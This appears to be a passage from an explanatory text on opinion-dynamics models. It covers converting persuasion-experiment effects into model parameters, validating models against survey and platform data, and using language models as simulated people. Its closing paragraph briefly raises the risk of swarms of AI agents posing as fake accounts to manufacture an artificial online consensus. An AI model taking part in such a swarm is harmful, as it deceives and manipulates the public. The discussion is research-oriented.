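It is tempting to take an effect of 9 percentage points from a persuasion experiment and set q, the influence strength in the majority-rule model, to 0.09. That would be a mistake, because q is the probability that an agent adopts the source's opinion in one round, in place of following its discussion group. At least four things separate the two numbers:

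- **Units.** Suppose 100 opponents at 30 on a 100-point scale each move up 9 points. They are all still opponents, and a two-opinion model records no change. If they had started at 45, all of them would have switched.
- **Exposure.** An experiment makes sure that people receive the message. A campaign reaches some people often and others never, and q also depends on how often people discuss the subject between messages.
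- **Fading.** Part of an effect measured immediately will have gone by the next discussion.
- **Spread between people.** The model already includes discussion. A field result that includes what people told their neighbours, such as the one from Mexico, would count that spread twice if it became q.

Both campaigns in the table start with 30% of people supporting the source's opinion. They use a one-sided message that wins over 10% of the opponents who hear it, so an experiment would measure the same effect for both.

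| | Occasional campaign | Constant campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per round of discussion | Half of people hear one | Everyone hears three |
| Share of the effect left at the next discussion | 40% | 100% |
| Influence strength q | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02 | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 |
| Support after six rounds | 2% | 99% |

The two values fall on either side of the model's threshold of 1/9, above which a one-sided source wins from any starting point. In the model, the same message therefore either fails almost completely or wins everyone over, and the experiment alone is not enough to predict which.

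Majority rule assumes that outvoted people always adopt the majority opinion, but in 58% of exchanges in the second experiment by Takács and colleagues, participants kept the same answer after seeing their partner's opinion. In *Bayesian Social Influence in the Online Realm*, Grabowicz reports experiments in which more than 2,500 people watched videos on copies of YouTube and Vimeo where the researchers controlled the comments. Between 5% and 40% of participants adopted the majority opinion in the comments.

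We can add this to the model. Let h be the probability that an outvoted person gives way. A one-sided source then wins from any starting point if

q > h / (8 + h)

and a balanced source keeps the population evenly split if

q > h / (2 + h)

| Share of outvoted people who give way (h) | q needed for a one-sided source to win | q needed for a balanced source to keep an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the original model | 11% | 33% |
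| 40% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The occasional campaign that failed at q = 0.02 would gain a majority in about 20 rounds at h = 5%, but at h = 40% it would still fail, with support falling to about 6%. The result depends on how persuasive the source is relative to other people, and persuasion experiments usually measure only the source's influence. Grabowicz's figures are a rough guide at best, since strangers' comments on a video may have much less influence than a friend's opinion on politics.

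### Fitting whole models to data

Researchers can also compare a model's results with real populations. Starnini and colleagues call this validation and distinguish it from calibration, which is estimating a model's parameters from data. They describe a field with many models and little data to test them. Reviews have noted this imbalance for more than a decade.

In the European Social Survey, the distribution of opinions varies less from year to year than between countries or topics, although surveys that follow the same people over time show that individuals often change their minds. Many distributions have five peaks, at the centre, at each extreme and between the centre and each extreme. Consensus and two hostile camps both look quite different from this, so a model that always ends in one of them does not match these results. But these surveys rarely record who talks to whom, so they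 cannot show which of the models' rules people follow.

We also cannot tell from a good fit to election results whether propaganda influenced voters, because different models can fit them. The voter model reproduces how vote shares varied between US counties in presidential elections from 1980 to 2012, and a model that combines contagion between voters with an outside influence explains similar data.

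A model can fit data from a platform well even when its rule for individuals is doubtful. According to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, Valensise and colleagues tested several mechanisms against data from different platforms. An earlier version of Ferraz de Arruda's model reproduced measured polarisation better on X than on other platforms. In the current version, the probability that a post pushes a reader away equals the distance between the post and the reader's opinion, as a share of the opinion scale. On average, readers therefore move away from any post that differs from their opinion by more than half the scale.

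The experiments gave different results. In the first experiment by Takács and colleagues, students moved about 10 points closer to an opinion half the scale away from their own, and the equation of Keijzer and colleagues puts the turning point at about 80%. X users may react more angrily than people in experiments, or the model may reproduce the right pattern for another reason, such as its rule that users unfollow people whose posts repel them.

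Newer methods estimate a confidence bound or a repulsion threshold from records of people's behaviour by finding the value that makes those records most likely. They assume that the model generated the data, so they produce a best-fitting value even if people have no such threshold. To learn whether a threshold exists, researchers have to compare the model with a rival that lacks one, as Keijzer and colleagues did.

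Most platform data also come from Twitter and, more recently, Reddit. Starnini and colleagues warn that opinions may behave differently on platforms that rely more heavily on algorithms, such as TikTok. They still see value in untested models, which let researchers explore hypothetical scenarios and check whether a proposed mechanism could produce a given outcome.

### Language models as simulated people

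Some researchers give each agent a language model instead of writing a rule for opinion change. The agent receives a description of a person, reads posts and writes replies. The simulation can therefore include the wording of messages, which numerical models leave out. Its realism depends on how well the language model imitates people.

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, show how much the results depend on the description. They gave six models 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 extracts from news articles. Half the texts used persuasion techniques such as slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was to endorse a text while playing a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The table gives the average ratings.

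| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Tweets with persuasion techniques | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| News without persuasion techniques | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| News with persuasion techniques | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

The models rated propaganda tweets low when they had no political role. Changing a few words in the prompt raised the average rating of the same tweets by 1.3 points and created a wide gap between the two sides' ratings. If a simulation using these models as agents found that propaganda polarises users, the prompts would have caused part of that polarisation.

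The study had no human participants for comparison, so it cannot show whether real partisans would differ as much. It also measured endorsement rather than opinion change, so its results cannot be used to calibrate a rule for how people update their opinions. All six language models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. Antelmi and colleagues recommend documenting and validating assigned roles before drawing conclusions about simulated populations.

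Starnini and colleagues describe further problems with using language models as stand-ins for people. The models can capture the average difference between groups but tend to make the members of each group too alike, which would make two camps look more separate than they are. Their predictions of experimental results correlate strongly with what people do but often exaggerate effect sizes. A value of q estimated from these predictions would probably be too high. Some agents also contradict themselves during a simulation.

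Language models are also harder to inspect than equations. When opinions split in a bounded-confidence model, a researcher can change the bound and see whether the split disappears. A population of language-model agents has no such parameter, so a split could come from the network, the prompts or patterns the model learned in training. In the simulations Starnini and colleagues describe, groups of language models tended to reach consensus with no incentive to agree, although consensus was harder to reach in larger groups. Simulated people might therefore agree for reasons that do not apply to real people.

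These problems matter less when the agents play fake accounts, since real campaigns can use the same software. Starnini and colleagues mention the risk that swarms of AI agents could create an artificial consensus online. A simulation could study how such a swarm coordinates and what it posts, but measuring its effect on opinion would still require human participants.
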